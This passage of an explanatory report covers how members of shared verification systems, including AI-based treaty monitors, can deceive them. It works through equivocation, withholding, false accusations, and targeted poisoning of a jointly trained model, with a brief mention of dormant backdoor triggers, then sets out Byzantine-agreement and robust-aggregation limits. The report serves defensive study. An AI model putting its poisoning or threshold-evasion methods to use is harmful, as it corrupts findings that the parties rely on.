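# Defending shared AI verification systems against a member who supplies false data

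## What a shared verification system is and how a member can deceive it

In a shared verification system, several parties supply data, and a common procedure, often an AI model, turns the data into a finding that they have all agreed to accept. States use such systems to check that other states are keeping a treaty, and companies, sensor operators or AI agents could use them to check compliance with their own rules. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process that lets the states in an agreement judge whether the others comply, and divides it into two kinds. A state carries out unilateral verification alone, with satellites or spies, while cooperative verification needs the active help of the state being checked. This dependence makes every shared system vulnerable, because the parties that supply the data are also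 bound by the rule, and any of them may have a reason to lie.

Such a system has four parts: the members, the inputs they supply, the procedure that combines those inputs, and the finding it produces. The inputs may be sensor readings, records, declarations or training data. The finding may be a yes or no, a count, or a graded judgment. A dishonest member controls only its own inputs, so it can affect the finding only through them. If the procedure is a model trained on the members' data, those inputs also affect the procedure itself.

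### Three arrangements, one of them in operation

In *Inspections without Inspectors*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, Morić and Korda (2025) propose that the United States and Russia check each other's nuclear forces by satellite, with no inspectors on the ground. Each state would declare the number, type and location of its missiles and bombers. It could also paint a code legible from orbit on each bomber, and the two states would keep the codes in a shared database. Radar satellites would watch the air bases in any weather, an AI algorithm would detect, classify and count the bombers, and optical satellites would read the codes when the sky was clear. The system would check whether each bomber is where its owner says it is, and a consultative body would take up disputes. Morić and Korda expect some cheating. A state could put an inflatable dummy in an empty silo, load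 a missile while no satellite is overhead, or pass the loading off as maintenance. They rely on inconsistencies that accumulate over the years to expose it, but concede that a deception involving only a few weapons could go undetected.

A proposal from Uppsala University would apply the idea to AI. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, came out of a research event in April 2026 and sketches a Global AI Monitoring Network for a future treaty. The network would use power-grid data, semiconductor export data, patterns in the use of cloud computing services, and measurements that members volunteer. An anomaly in the computing data would automatically trigger an inspection, so no state would have to request one. In past treaties, states have tended not to demand a formal inspection when the suspect was backed by a great power. But an automatic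 trigger also seems to create an opening for deception, since a state that learns the threshold can stay just below it or cause a false alarm in a rival's territory. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of the triggers to later work.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, already runs a system of this sort. It compares a state's declarations with its own inspectors' measurements and with outside material such as satellite images, scientific papers and tips from other states. According to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*, the great majority of the information it uses comes from states' own declarations, and very little comes from third parties. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, credits this comparison with making the agency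 work at all. The IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* explains that the agency may conclude that all of a state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, or only that the declared material did. In 2024, by the IAEA's count, 137 states had accepted both a comprehensive agreement and the additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, and the agency reached the broader conclusion for 75 of them. The narrower conclusion means that the agency has not finished ruling out undeclared material, not that it accuses the state of having any.

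### Seven states and an alarm

Suppose seven states, A to G, agree to ban one kind of underground plant. Digging such a plant shakes the ground, running it takes a lot of electricity, and the excavated rock has to be dumped where satellites can see it. Each state therefore shares its seismometer recordings, reports the hourly load on its power grid, and contributes satellite images, including images of its neighbours. Each has also supplied old recordings labelled by cause (quarry blast, earthquake, tunnelling), and the seven have trained one model on the combined data. Every week the model scores each district using the new data. One Monday it raises an alarm over a mountain district in state C.

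By convention, n is the number of members, here seven, and f is the number of dishonest members, which nobody knows. The alarm may be correct, or it may come from a broken instrument, an image that a rival of C forged, or bad training data. If the model had raised no alarm, that result would have been doubtful for the same reasons.

### Ways to deceive

The crudest way is to withhold data. C stops reporting from the substation that feeds the mountain district and blames repairs. The other six members notice the gap at once, but they cannot tell what the missing data would show. Iran has put the IAEA in this position. It has not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*), and its stock of highly enriched uranium remains unaccounted for. Four Western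 powers call this "stonewalling". Iran says that talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Morić and Korda hold that a refusal to cooperate is a better sign of non-compliance than anything inspectors usually find on site. That may be true as a rule, but a state that refuses will nearly always give a reason, and the reason may be plausible.

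More boldly, C could keep reporting but tell every other state that the district draws 40 megawatts when it draws 90. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016), a work on software that survives errors, calls a failure consistent when all users perceive it in the same way. Here the six other states all agree on what C reported, but their agreement is not evidence that the report is true.

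Equivocation means telling different members different things about the same matter, and it produces an inconsistent failure. C sends A, B and D the true recording of the week's tremors and sends E, F and G a false, quiet one. All six run the same model, but only A, B and D get an alarm, so each group has reason to suspect the other of tampering. The deception works even if no one believes C, as long as the members disagree about which copy is genuine.

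Data poisoning happens earlier, possibly years before the alarm. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, defines it as the intentional manipulation of training data in order to subvert what a model learns. When the seven were assembling their old recordings, C labelled its tunnelling as quarry blasting. The model learned to pass over tunnelling of that sort, so C can now send perfectly true readings and still escape. Hershkovitz separates untargeted attacks, which degrade a model across the board, from targeted ones, which change its output on chosen cases and leave its accuracy elsewhere intact. C would want the targeted kind, because a model that is right about everything except C's tunnels will pass an ordinary test. (Some attackers go further and plant a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input.)

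A member can also supply false data to frame someone else. E, a rival of C, doctors a satellite image to show a heap of fresh rock on C's mountainside, and the model flags it. Something similar happened before the Iraq war. The US broadcaster VOA reported that in March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that documents from "a number of states" about a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq were not authentic. His agency had compared their format, contents and signatures with correspondence from Niger's government. The United States was one of the states that had supplied the documents, but it may not have been lying. The CIA memo *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), written days later, records that a foreign government had given the documents to the United States, which voiced doubts about them when it passed them on. A member can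 therefore bring a false accusation into a system without having invented it.

### Faults, lies and poisoners

Bad data also arises by accident. A seismometer in state D whose clock has drifted will make a tremor appear to come from the wrong valley, and the record will look just like one that D falsified. Computer scientists call a component Byzantine if it departs arbitrarily from its intended behaviour, and *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) notes that the cause can be malice or a temporary malfunction. A Byzantine member is therefore one that may do anything, including equivocate and collude with others.

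A wrong number does the same damage to the finding whether it is deliberate or accidental, but the cause matters a good deal for the defence. *Decentralized Validation for Non-malicious Arbitrary Fault Tolerance in Paxos* (2020) separates malicious faults from non-malicious ones, such as corruption of data in memory or on the network, and observes that an algorithm can be simpler if it only has to survive the non-malicious kind. A checksum, a short number computed from a file, will expose a recording that the network garbled, but not one that a state altered before computing the checksum. The cause also matters for punishment, because expelling D over a bad clock would be unjust and would deprive the system of an honest member.

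Suppose that the seven states train their model by each working on its own recordings and sending the group an update, a list of numbers that sets out how to adjust the model. A poisoner may compute its update exactly as prescribed, but from false recordings. A Byzantine member can skip the computation and send any numbers it likes, which Hershkovitz would class as model poisoning. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to keep the two apart. The loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, limits how strongly false data can push the model, but it does not limit invented numbers. Byzantine members can therefore do more harm to the model's performance on data it has not seen. That result is about overall performance, and the seven states have a narrower worry. Mislabelling one kind of tremor might hide the plant while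 barely changing the average error.

### Noticing, finding and naming

Noticing that someone lies, reaching the right finding anyway, and identifying the liar are separate goals, and a system can achieve one while failing at the others. North Korea's first declaration to the IAEA is the clearest real case. In May 1992 North Korea declared its nuclear material and said it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel in a single campaign. Inspectors took samples, and by July the agency had noticed that the plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel and that the plutonium and the waste did not match each other, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The agency asked to see two sites it believed were connected with nuclear waste, North Korea refused, and on 1 April 1993 the agency's board declared the state in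 non-compliance.

North Korea was easy to identify as the responsible state because it alone had made the declaration. Even so, the board's formal ground was the refusal of access, a form of withholding, and the board did not have to prove that the declaration was a lie. Most importantly, the agency could not rule out that North Korea had additional plutonium, in "grams or kilograms", which is roughly the difference between a laboratory sample and a bomb. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) acknowledges that the agency was never able to verify that the declaration was complete and correct. By contrast, the agency correctly found that the Niger papers were false, but this did not show who had forged them.

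The three goals need different conditions. Noticing a lie requires two accounts of the same fact that can be compared, as the IAEA could compare its samples with the declaration. If only C meters its grid and it reports a false but plausible load, nothing contradicts the report and nobody notices the lie. Even when two accounts conflict, the conflict alone does not show which is false. If C's seismometer shows a quiet week and B's, just across the border, shows digging, one of the two is wrong, but there is not yet any reason to believe B over C. *A Survey of Fault-Tolerance and Fault-Recovery Techniques in Parallel Systems* describes the same problem among computers with Byzantine faults, where the working machines cannot automatically detect that any machine has failed and, if they do learn of a failure, still do not know which machine it was.

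The system can sometimes reach the right finding without detecting the false report or identifying who sent it. If five more stations picked up the same digging, the median of the reported values will be close to the truth. Identifying the liar has the most requirements. The other states need a record that C cannot disown, evidence that the record is false, and, if they want to punish C, some reason to think that C knew it was false.

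### Why no single fraction answers the question

The fraction of dishonest members that a shared verification system can tolerate depends on the goal and the kind of lie. Suppose C is the only dishonest state of the seven. If C misreports a tremor that every station recorded, six true values contradict its false one. If C misreports the load on a grid that it alone meters, the honest states have no data to check the number against, however many of them there are. If C equivocates, the outcome depends on whether the other six compare what C sent to each of them. In any of these cases, the system may reach the right finding without identifying C as the liar, so a figure that holds for one goal is a poor guide to the figure for another.

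Collusion changes the count again. Two broken instruments will rarely produce the same false reading, but if E forges an image of fresh rock in C's mountains and F forges a matching seismic record, each forgery corroborates the other. For poisoning, the number of states may be the wrong thing to count. If C has most of the region's mines, it could supply 60 per cent of the tunnelling examples in the training data, even though it is only one of seven members.

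## Agreeing on one record: the one-third limit

If C sends one recording to A, B and D and a different one to E, F and G, the six can compare copies, but this helps only if each state is honest about what C sent it. C may have an accomplice among them. When E tells A that C reported a quiet week, A cannot tell whether C lied to E or E is lying about C.

Byzantine agreement is the task of settling on a single record even when some members are dishonest. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents it as a story about generals camped around an enemy city, some of them traitors, who can communicate only by messenger. One member, the sender, has a value to pass to the other n − 1 members, the receivers. A procedure achieves Byzantine agreement if it meets two conditions whatever the dishonest members do. Agreement means that all honest receivers record the same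 value. Validity means that if the sender is honest, every honest receiver records the value it sent.

Either condition is easy to meet alone, but meeting both is difficult. The states would always agree if they recorded "quiet" every week without reading their messages, and they would satisfy validity if each wrote down whatever C told it. The seven states would run the procedure seven times a week, once with each state as sender, so that all honest members finish with the same list of seven reports.

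A trusted central body would remove the problem. A state that declares its nuclear material to the IAEA has only one recipient, so it cannot give different versions to different recipients. Byzantine agreement is for members who have no central body or do not trust the one they have. Posting every report on a shared server does not solve the problem, because whoever runs the server can show different pages to different visitors.

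### Three members and one liar

Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, and C has to report "digging" or "quiet" to the other two. Each state knows who sent it a message, but messages are unsigned, so B can lie to A about what C said.

Suppose first that C is honest and sends "digging" to both A and B. B falsely tells A that C said "quiet". Since C is honest, validity requires A to record "digging".

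Now suppose C is the liar. It sends "digging" to A and "quiet" to B, and B truthfully tells A that C said "quiet". A has again received "digging" from C and "quiet" from B, so it cannot tell that the liar is now C and must again record "digging".

B has the same problem. If C were honest and sent "quiet" to both A and B, but A lied about it, B would receive "quiet" from C and "digging" from A, and would have to record "quiet" to satisfy validity. B receives the same two messages when C is the liar, so it records "quiet" then too. A and B therefore end up with different records, even though both are honest and followed the procedure.

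Asking more questions does not seem to help A and B settle the matter, because a liar that sticks to its story can answer every question as an honest state would. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of this kind of reasoning, since they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. They refer to an earlier paper for a rigorous proof. *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) gives a later style of argument that covers conversations of any length at once.

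Suppose someone has written programs for A, B and C that withstand one liar. Take two copies of each program and connect the six machines in a ring, in the order C, A, B, C, A, B. Each machine is then connected to one copy of each of the other two programs, as it would be in a group of three. Give one copy of C the reading "digging" and the other "quiet", and consider the neighbouring A and B where A is next to the "digging" copy and B is next to the "quiet" one.

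- A and the "digging" copy of C receive only messages that one dishonest B could have sent them, by running the other four programs itself. They are therefore in the position of two honest members facing one liar, and validity makes A record "digging".
- B and the "quiet" copy of C are likewise in the position of two honest members facing a dishonest A, so B records "quiet".
- A and B together receive only what one dishonest C could have sent them, so agreement makes them record the same value.

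They cannot do all of this, so the programs cannot exist. The argument assumes only that the messages are unsigned and that a program given the same inputs always does the same thing.

### From three members to 3f + 1

Six states cannot withstand two liars, because any procedure that let them do so would also let three states withstand one, which is impossible. Each of the three states would simulate two members of the six-state group. A single dishonest state would control only the two members it simulates, and the procedure can withstand two liars. The honest simulated members would therefore all record the same value, and each honest state could copy that value from the members it simulates.

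The same construction works for every f. If n is 3f or less, the members fit into three groups of at most f each, and a working procedure would again solve the three-member case. Unsigned agreement therefore needs

n ≥ 3f + 1,

which means that the dishonest share must be below one third. Four states can tolerate one liar, seven can tolerate two, and ten can tolerate three. An eighth and a ninth state would add nothing to the tolerance of the seven.

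Rough agreement is just as hard to reach as exact agreement. Lamport and colleagues prove this for generals who must attack within ten minutes of one another, and the same proof works for grid loads. Suppose the states only need to record loads within 10 megawatts of one another, and within 10 megawatts of what C reported if C is honest. If three states could do this despite one liar, C could report 0 to mean "quiet" and 60 to mean "digging". A receiver that ended up with 10 or less would record "quiet", and one with 50 or more would record "digging". A receiver in between would copy the other's answer, or record "quiet" if the other was undecided too. Two honest receivers are never more than 10 apart, so they could not start from opposite answers and would always finish with the same one. The three states would then have reached exact agreement despite one liar, which is impossible.

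### How four members manage it

Agreement is possible with 3f + 1 or more members, so the limit is exact. The oral-messages algorithm of Lamport and colleagues assumes that every message between honest members arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can tell when a message has failed to arrive.

Suppose C sends its weekly count of tremors to A, B and D, and at most one of the four lies. Each recipient then tells the other two what it received, so each holds three values, one directly from C and two relayed by the others. Each records the majority value. If there is no majority, it records either a default such as "no report" or the median, whichever rule they all agreed on in advance.

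Suppose the liar is D, a relay. C honestly sends 12 to everyone, but D tells A that C said 0 and tells B that C said 30. A then holds 12, 12 and 0, while B holds 12, 12 and 30. Both still record 12, so D has not changed the record, although A and B each have a conflicting value that they cannot yet explain.

If C is the liar, it might send 12 to A, 0 to B and 30 to D. All three relay honestly, so each holds all three values. No value has a majority, but A, B and D apply the same rule to the same list and get the same result, either "no report" or the median, 12, depending on the rule. Agreement holds, and validity does not apply because the sender was dishonest. With three states, each receiver would hold only one direct value and one relayed value, and a single lie could produce a tie.

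### Seven members, two liars and 156 messages

Seven states with two liars need a third round. Suppose C and E are colluding. C sends "digging" to A, B and D, and "quiet" to F and G. E then tells A that C said "digging", and tells B that C said "quiet". A counts four votes out of six for "digging" and records it. B counts three against three and records the default, "quiet". One round of relaying was not enough because E gave A and B different reports of C's already inconsistent messages.

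The algorithm therefore treats each relayed value as a new report that the receivers must agree on separately. When E passes on what C said, the other five receivers also compare what E told each of them. C takes no part in this, so if C is dishonest, at most one liar remains among the six receivers, and the procedure for one liar is enough. If C is honest, both liars may be among the six, but the four honest receivers relay the true value and outvote them.

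For a single report the count is as follows:

| Round | What happens | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sender reports to 6 receivers | 6 |
| 2 | Each of the 6 tells the 5 others | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| 3 | Each receiver of a relayed value tells the 4 remaining | 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 |
| | Total | 156 |

If all seven states report every week, they exchange 1,092 messages a week, which software can handle easily. But the number grows quickly, and ten states with three liars would need 3,609 messages for a single report. *An Efficient Algorithm for Byzantine Agreement without Authentication* (Dolev, Fischer and colleagues, 1982) presents a method that sends fewer messages but takes more rounds. To tolerate f liars, it needs 2f + 3 rounds, while the oral-messages algorithm needs f + 1. No procedure can guarantee agreement in fewer than f + 1 rounds.

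Their method uses two thresholds. If a member has not witnessed a claim itself, it repeats the claim only after f + 1 members have vouched for it, because at least one of them must be honest. It treats the claim as confirmed after 2f + 1 members have vouched for it. At least f + 1 of those are honest, which is enough to persuade every other honest member to repeat the claim. For the seven states, f is two, so the thresholds are three and five.

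All these procedures need a value of f before they start, and nobody knows the true one. The seven states could prepare for two liars when there are three. Dolev and colleagues point out that agreement may then fail without any honest member noticing. This seems to me the approach's most uncomfortable feature, because the states would keep trusting a common record they no longer had.

### What signatures change

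A digital signature is a number that a member computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone can check it, but only the holder of the key should be able to produce it. Suppose C signs "digging" for A and "quiet" for B. When A and B exchange copies, each holds two contradictory reports that both carry C's signature. They apply the same rule for contradictory reports, so they agree. Signatures therefore let three states tolerate one liar, which was impossible without them.

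The ring argument works only if a dishonest B can imitate a second copy of C with a different reading. B cannot do that if every message from C must carry a signature that B cannot make, so the argument fails in that case.

In the general version, a receiver that sees a new signed value adds its own signature and forwards the value to everyone who has not yet signed it. This continues for f + 1 rounds so that a liar cannot succeed by waiting. Suppose there are two liars, C and E, who hold back a second signed report until the last round and then show it only to A. With two liars, the last round is the third, and A accepts a value in that round only if it carries the signatures of C and two relays. At most one of those relays can be dishonest, so the other is honest and has already sent the value to everyone.

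Lamport and colleagues prove that this works for any number of liars. If five of the seven states were dishonest, the two honest ones would still hold identical lists, though five of the seven entries might be false. Deciding which entries to believe is a separate task for majority estimation. The contradictory signatures also identify C as an equivocator, which matters later for excluding it. Numbering or dating every report prevents a liar from presenting C's signed "quiet" from last week as this week's.

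### If someone can forge a signature

The signed algorithm depends on nobody being able to forge an honest member's signature. Lamport and colleagues concede that no one can guarantee this, because a signature is only a piece of data and a liar might guess it. Designers can make the chance of forgery as small as they like when faults are random, but they have to rely on cryptography against an intelligent adversary.

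On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical flaws in part of the cryptography that internet security depends on, through tests of unreleased AI models. The companies say that the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. They name no algorithm, do not mention signatures, and are withholding their methods. It is therefore unclear from their statement whether anyone can currently forge signatures in systems that still use older schemes.

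Outsiders have tried to infer more from the US government's advice. ONCD, NSA, and CISA, three US cybersecurity bodies, had already said on 2 December that the discoveries affected some cryptography in use, without saying which. In guidance issued the same day, the NSA told operators of sensitive networks to find and remove several cryptographic methods, including some that companies widely use to sign software. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the NSA does not say in the guidance that anyone has broken these methods. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the list that 256-bit elliptic curves, which underlie several common signature schemes, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. This is an expert's inference, but Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns that such clues may or may not be accurate.

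There is firmer evidence that AI can find attacks on signature schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that a Claude model found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that was not in use. The attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, and anyone can check that it recovers keys and signs messages of the attacker's choice (*some notes about anthropics new results*, 2026). An attacker who could do this to a scheme in use could sign a second report in C's name and make an honest C look like an equivocator.

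If signatures failed, the seven states could again tolerate at most two liars. The unsigned algorithm would still require each state to know who sent a message, and Lamport and colleagues suggest fixed lines between members for this. States that communicate over the internet would probably use cryptography to identify one another, so the same weakness could undermine both the signed and unsigned algorithms. It would be prudent for the seven to use the post-quantum standards and still plan for no more than two liars.

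### Late messages

Both algorithms also assume that a member can tell when another member has not sent a message. In practice, the member waits until a deadline, which requires message delays to have a known limit and the members' clocks to stay roughly in step. Keeping the clocks in step when some members are dishonest is as hard as Byzantine agreement.

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), study a closely related task when timing is less dependable. Delays may have a limit that nobody knows, or a known limit that holds only after some unknown moment. Every member starts with a value, and the honest ones must settle on a single value. If all started with the same value, they must choose that one. The seven states would face this task if each ran the model itself and they then had to issue one finding. The table gives the smallest number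 of members that can withstand f faulty ones.

| Fault | Known limit on delay | Limit unknown, or holding only eventually | No limit on delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members stop working | Any number | 2f + 1 | Impossible |
| Members lie, messages signed | Any number | 3f + 1 | Impossible |
| Members lie, messages unsigned | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | Impossible |

When timing is unreliable, signatures no longer raise the number of liars that the members can tolerate. If two of six states may be liars, a state cannot wait to hear from all six, because the liars may never reply. It must be ready to decide after hearing from four. Two groups of four may have only two members in common, and those two may be the liars, who sign contradictory statements for the two groups. The groups could expose the liars by comparing signatures, but by then both groups might have decided. With seven states, a decision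 needs five. Any two groups of five share at least three members, of whom at least one is honest.

Setting a short deadline and treating every late member as dishonest is a poor solution. Dwork and colleagues reject it because all the members could soon count as faulty if the deadline is too short. Their own procedures never let honest members reach different decisions, however late the messages are, but the decision has to wait until the network settles. That delay is reasonable for a weekly finding. The seven could also allow a full day for each round, which might make the timing reliable enough for signatures to offer an advantage again.

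If delays have no limit, even one member that merely stops working can make it impossible to guarantee a decision, because the others can never tell whether it is dead or slow. Some attempts can still succeed. *Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility*, a Harvard lecture, states only that no algorithm in this setting can cope with every possible single failure.

### Missing links

So far, every state has been able to communicate directly with every other. Suppose instead that A and B can communicate only through C. C can then alter or drop any message between them, and no procedure can help them agree on one record.

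Without signatures, the network must have enough separate routes for honest relays to outvote dishonest ones. *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* shows that tolerating f dishonest members requires a connectivity of at least 2f + 1, meaning that removing fewer than 2f + 1 members cannot split the network, as well as more than 3f members in total. Seven states with two liars would need at least five separate routes between any two states without a direct line. Lamport and colleagues' version of the oral-messages algorithm for incomplete networks needs even more connections, and with exactly 3f + 1 members it needs a direct line between every pair. A broken line also reduces the number of dishonest members the system can tolerate, because members cannot distinguish it from a dishonest member at one end.

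When timing is reliable, signatures make the requirement much weaker. The honest members only need to form a connected network, so that a signed report can travel between any two of them without passing through a dishonest member. A chain of honest states is enough, although a longer chain takes more rounds. If a line breaks, the network loses a route, but the break cannot create a false report.

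### The same lie to everyone

If C sends its false grid report of 40 megawatts instead of 90 to all six other states, every honest state receives 40, hears from the other honest states that they received 40, and records 40. Agreement holds, and validity does not apply because C is dishonest, so the procedure has worked correctly even though the record is false.

Better signatures would not help, since they would show only that C sent the figure. Lamport and colleagues write that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their solution can only ensure that everyone uses the same ones. For important inputs they recommend several separate devices, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system.

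Having several devices is not enough unless the states agree on what each one reported. Suppose the seven states each estimate, on a scale of 0 to 100, how likely it is that the tremors come from digging, and raise an alarm if the median is above 50. The six states other than C report 30, 35, 45, 55, 60 and 70. If C reports 20, the median is 45 and there is no alarm. If C reports 90, the median is 55 and they raise an alarm. By sending 20 to half of the other states and 90 to the rest, C can convince one half that the treaty's procedure has found no violation and the other half that it has found one. Either finding would be defensible when the estimates are so evenly divided, but the states cannot act on both. Byzantine agreement ensures that every honest state records the same estimate from C, so they all compute the same median.

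Agreeing on one record also makes lying harder. A state that can tell different members different things can fit each lie to what the recipient already knows. C could send the true recording to B, which has its own seismometer just across the border, and the quiet one to G, which is too far away to check. If all the states must hold the same recording, C has to choose one version, and B can compare it with its own instrument. Only C meters the grid load, so agreement on that figure establishes what C reported but not whether it is true.

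## Finding the truth in conflicting reports: the one-half limit

Once the honest states hold the same list of reports, they still have to decide what happened. If several stations measured the same thing, the states can combine the readings into one value with a formula called an aggregation rule. Some rules fail after a single lie, while others work until the liars are in the majority.

Suppose each of the seven states runs one seismic station that can detect tremors from the mountain in C. Each station counts the mountain's tremors from last week. The honest counts differ slightly because the instruments differ. The counts for A to G are 46, 48, 49, 50, 51, 52 and 54. The mean is 50, and so is the median, the middle value of the sorted counts.

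E reports 751 instead of 51 to make C's digging look far worse than it is. The table shows the results when other states also report 751.

| Stations that lie | Reports in order | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46, 48, 49, 50, 51, 52, 54 | 50 | 50 |
| E | 46, 48, 49, 50, 52, 54, 751 | 150 | 50 |
| E, F, G | 46, 48, 49, 50, 751, 751, 751 | 349 | 50 |
| D, E, F, G | 46, 48, 49, 751, 751, 751, 751 | 450 | 751 |

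A single liar can move the mean as far as it likes, because adding 7 to its own count raises the mean by 1. Three liars cannot push the median outside the range of the honest counts, here 46 to 50, but they can choose where in that range it falls. If the treaty set the alarm at 48 tremors, three liars could decide whether it went off.

The breakdown point of an aggregation rule is the smallest fraction of reports that someone must replace to push the result arbitrarily far from the right answer. *Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) uses this definition. For seven stations, the breakdown point is 1/7 for the mean and 4/7 for the median. Other statisticians use the largest fraction that a rule can tolerate. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) follows this convention, under which the breakdown point for seven stations is 0 for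 the mean and 3/7 for the median. Under either convention, the median's breakdown point approaches one half as the number of stations grows.

Seven states can tolerate at most two liars when agreeing on a shared record without signatures. With three liars, the median would still be reliable, but the honest states might be calculating it from different lists of reports.

### Why no rule does better

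Given four premises, no rule can cope with more liars than the median can. Suppose that, of six stations, A, B and C report 50 tremors and D, E and F report 750.

- The six reports are the only evidence.
- A dishonest station can send anything that an honest one could send.
- Any three of the six may be the dishonest ones.
- Both 50 and 750 are possible true counts.

In one world there were 50 tremors and D, E and F are lying, while in another there were 750 and A, B and C are lying. The second, third and fourth premises allow both worlds, and the states receive the same six reports in each. By the first premise they have no other information, so a rule must return the same answer in both. Any answer is wrong by at least 350 in one of them, and a bigger lie would make the error bigger.

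No rule for combining reports from seven stations can withstand four liars. Suppose A, B and C report 50 and the other four report 750. The rule would have to return about 50 in case the four are lying, but also about 750 in case the three are. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) make the same observation about large data sets in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. If half the data is fake, it may look exactly like the real half except for a shift in its average.

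Statisticians have proved a version of the one-half limit for every rule that is translation equivariant, meaning that if all stations add 100 to their counts, the result also rises by 100. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* outlines the proof for an even number of stations. Given six honest counts, liars can either add a large number c to the first three or subtract c from the last three. Subtracting c from every entry of the first false list gives the second, so the rule's results for the two lists must differ by c. At least one of them is therefore c/2 or more away from the result for the honest counts. For n stations, the highest possible breakdown point for such a rule is (n + 1)/2, rounded down, divided by n. For seven stations that is 4/7, which the median achieves.

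The one-half limit may not hold if a premise is false. Davies and Gather note that anyone who knows the possible range of the answer can construct a rule with a breakdown point of 1. For example, if the power line to C's mountain cannot carry more than 100 megawatts, a rule can cap its result at 100, and nobody can push it to infinity. This does not help much, since C's false report of 40 megawatts instead of 90 is below the cap. A rule that always returns 50, whatever the data, would also have a breakdown point of 1. The measure rules out only unlimited errors, and a limited error may be enough for C. The measure also does not suit yes-or-no findings, which have no far-off values, but the two-worlds argument still applies to them, so three reports of "digging" and three of "quiet" do not settle which is true.

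Liars may also fail to imitate honest stations. If four stations broke down separately and reported 3, 120, 800 and 9,000, the three honest counts near 48 would stand out because they are close together. Davies and Gather note that it may be possible to find a small set of points close to a straight line even when 99 per cent of the data is noise. Looking for such patterns helps against accidental errors, but states that coordinate can make their false reports match.

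### Stations that each see part of the picture

The seven states' sensors usually measure different things, and these change over time. Suppose we describe C's tunnel by its length and the constant speed at which C extends it. (Engineers call these two numbers the system's "state", but in this report a state is a country.) A satellite image of the rock heap gives the length, and two images a week apart also give the speed. A seismometer detects only the speed, so no number of seismometers can show how long the tunnel is.

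A system is observable if true sensor readings over a period determine its condition. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, call a system s-sparse observable if it remains observable after the loss of any s sensors. They prove that one can always recover the system's condition despite s false sensors if and only if the system is 2s-sparse observable.

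The same two scenarios explain the factor of two. Suppose the readings from all but 2s sensors fit a tunnel of either 300 or 500 metres, and those 2s sensors are split into two halves of s each. If the tunnel is 300 metres long, the first half can send false readings that indicate 500, and if it is 500 metres long, the second half can send false readings that indicate 300. In both cases the first half indicates 500, the second half indicates 300, and the other sensors' readings fit either length.

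The converse also holds. Suppose two different conditions each explain the reports with at most s false sensors. Removing every sensor that is false under either explanation removes at most 2s sensors. The remaining reports fit both conditions, so they cannot distinguish between the two, and the system is not 2s-sparse observable.

With four satellites and three seismometers, the seven states can lose any three sensors and still have a satellite, but they could lose all four satellites if they lost four sensors. The system is therefore 3-sparse observable. Tolerating s false sensors requires that the system remain observable after losing any 2s, so this one tolerates only one false sensor. If two satellites indicate 300 metres and two indicate 500, the seismometer readings fit both, and the states cannot tell which pair is false. Seven satellites would tolerate three false ones, as the median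 does. No arrangement can tolerate false data from half its sensors, because removing twice that many would leave none.

These results assume that the system follows known linear equations, that honest readings contain no noise, and that the same sensors stay false throughout, though they may send anything. To find the system's condition, a computer can try each set of sensors that might be honest and check whether its readings fit together. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) reports a simulation of this method with five noisy sensors, two of them false. Only the honest set passed, out of ten possible sets of three. The number of sets grows quickly with the number of sensors, and *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) shows that the general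 problem is NP-hard, so no known method always stays fast as the system grows. The seven states have only 35 sets of four to try, so this is not an obstacle for them.

Noise makes small lies harder to catch, because two honest stations will also disagree. Mishra and colleagues compare readings over a long period and look for attacks that raise the average error above what noise alone would cause. C could still change its numbers by a smaller amount without being caught, but this would have little effect unless the true value was already close to the alarm threshold.

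### Noticing, correcting and naming

Mishra and colleagues also explain the factor of two by analogy with error-correcting codes, which engineers use to send data over unreliable lines. A code adds extra symbols to each message so that any two valid messages differ in many places, and the number of those places is their Hamming distance. If all valid messages are at least d apart, fewer than d errors cannot turn one into another, so the receiver will notice that something is wrong. To correct the errors, the receiver chooses the nearest valid message. This always works only if there are fewer than d/2 errors, because otherwise a wrong message may be at least as near as the right one.

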